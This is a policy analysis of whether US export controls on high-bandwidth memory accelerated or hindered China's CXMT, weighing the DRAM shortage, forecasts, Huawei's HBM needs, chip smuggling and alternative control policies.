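Demand for AI chips could explain much of the timing of CXMT's move into HBM. HBM was a small market until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and CXMT made stacking a priority the following year. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also expanded HBM production rapidly, though none of them faced a ban on buying it. Even without the controls, CXMT would probably have entered the HBM market eventually, as it did with phone memory.

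Since 2025, the world memory shortage has mattered more than the HBM export ban. Sherri Wang (2026) noted in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that the shortage helped CXMT earn 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, which gives the company more money for HBM. Beijing has announced no HBM subsidy close to that amount. If CXMT's HBM output rises quickly in 2027, the shortage may be a bigger cause than the ban.

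But the shortage also gives CXMT a reason to make ordinary DRAM, which has been more profitable than HBM. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) reports that even American companies are now considering buying Chinese DRAM. Without the ban, CXMT would have had the same profits but less reason to spend them on HBM. The ban and state pressure therefore probably affect how CXMT divides its wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM more than how much money it has.

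### Whether CXMT succeeded sooner

Forecasts from before the ban are the best available guide to what would have happened without it. Wang reports in *Mapping China's HBM Advances* that SemiAnalysis projected in January 2024 that CXMT's HBM3E could begin shipping by mid-2025. CXMT was making only small quantities in August 2026, according to The Information, and Downing found no Chinese HBM in volume production that November. This is evidence that the ban did not speed CXMT up, though SemiAnalysis may have been too optimistic.

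Another forecast probably gave CXMT too long to catch up, which makes it look as if the ban sped up the company's progress. When the ban came out, Wang thought CXMT would need six to eight years to match the most advanced HBM of the time. It began making HBM3E, at least in name, in less than two. But by the spring of 2025, Wang had already cut the estimated gap to three or four years, after learning more about CXMT's plans and its progress in DRAM. The ban could hardly have caused that much technical progress in a few months.

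CXMT's clearest early success, HBM2, came before the ban. TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* (August 2024) described the product as about two years ahead of schedule. At that point CXMT could still get American tools under licence and help from their makers. Wang reports that American suppliers told their maintenance staff to leave CXMT as the restrictions tightened. CXMT then missed its 2026 target for HBM3. The order of events fits the view that foreign help sped CXMT up and losing some of it slowed the company down, but HBM3 is also much harder to make than HBM2.

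### Whether China has more AI computing power

Even if the ban speeds up CXMT's work on HBM, China could still have less computing power for years than it would have without the ban, because it loses foreign HBM immediately and gains domestic HBM only later.

If the ban brought CXMT's whole HBM expansion forward by a year, which is a generous assumption, CXMT would have made about one extra year's worth of stacks by the end of 2028, at the 2028 rate. SemiAnalysis's forecast implies an average of 77,500 HBM wafers a month that year, or about 17 million 8-high stacks at a 25% yield. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks for the chips it made from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At roughly that rate, without the ban, it would have bought more than CXMT's extra output from abroad between 2026 and 2028, at 23 million stacks.

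China would therefore still be 6 million stacks short at the end of 2028. At a 50% yield, CXMT's extra output would be 34 million stacks, more than enough to make up for the loss. The calculation leaves out smuggling, which reduces the loss. It also assumes that Huawei would not have bought more HBM as demand grew, which it surely would have. In 2026 China is worse off in either case, because CXMT has made so little HBM.

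Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been, according to CSIS. In 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought they were helping China. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports Chinese analysts' view that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing power and that demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips.

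Domestic HBM is also only one source of China's computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI puts Huawei's total 2026 output at 880,000. The Nvidia figure probably covers several years, but it shows that enforcement could affect China's computing power as much as anything CXMT does.

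### Selling HBM while denying tools

If CXMT has customers because of the ban, the United States could take them away by allowing sales of finished HBM to China while restricting the tools to make it. The argument for this resembles the one for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, except that the memory would go into Chinese accelerators.

Relaxing the controls to allow HBM sales would give China a large immediate benefit. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Huawei could turn all 750,000 of its Ascend 950PRs into 950DTs with about 3.75 million suitable HBM stacks, allowing for packaging losses. That would raise the total memory bandwidth of its Ascend output that year by nearly half. Chinese companies would also stockpile HBM, as they did in 2024, so the United States would have to limit monthly sales for a later cutoff to be effective.

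The benefit of allowing HBM sales to China is less certain. Cheap Korean stacks would make CXMT's HBM much less attractive, but Beijing could require companies to buy it anyway. It has already restricted imports of the H200 to protect Huawei's market. But Beijing has also asked for access to foreign HBM, so it might let CXMT's customers buy abroad for a while to get more of Huawei's Ascend chips. Sales would probably slow CXMT's HBM expansion without stopping it.

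Denying both HBM and tools would avoid giving Huawei more memory, but would leave CXMT with its protected market. It would also limit HBM output less now than it would have in 2024. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to have total DRAM capacity of 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Even if that never grew, CXMT could reach SemiAnalysis's 2028 forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers by converting 29% of it. CXMT would need more TSV and stacking equipment, much of which Chinese companies can already make or are developing, and would have to give up a lot of ordinary DRAM. A full tool ban would therefore mostly affect the cost, yield and technology of CXMT's HBM.

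The table compares these two policies with the present one. The first forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, and the other two are rough judgements based on it. The 55,000 figure is the capacity SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2027, about when CXMT's stockpiled tools may run out.

| Policy | CXMT's HBM wafers a month, end of 2028 | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deny HBM but leave gaps in the tool controls, roughly as now | About 100,000 | CXMT falls far short although it can still buy foreign tools |
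| Deny both | 55,000 to 100,000, with lower yields | CXMT passes 100,000 at a yield above 50% with few new foreign tools |
| Sell HBM, deny tools | Below 55,000 | CXMT's HBM capacity keeps growing on schedule because Beijing makes companies buy from it |

Both sides of the argument over whether the controls backfired could explain CXMT reaching 100,000 wafers, so the origin of its new machines would be more informative. If most come from Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron and ASML, gaps in the controls better explain the increase in output. If most come from Naura, AMEC and other Chinese companies, and the yield is still good, the controls probably did help China build an industry that it had failed to build with subsidies alone.
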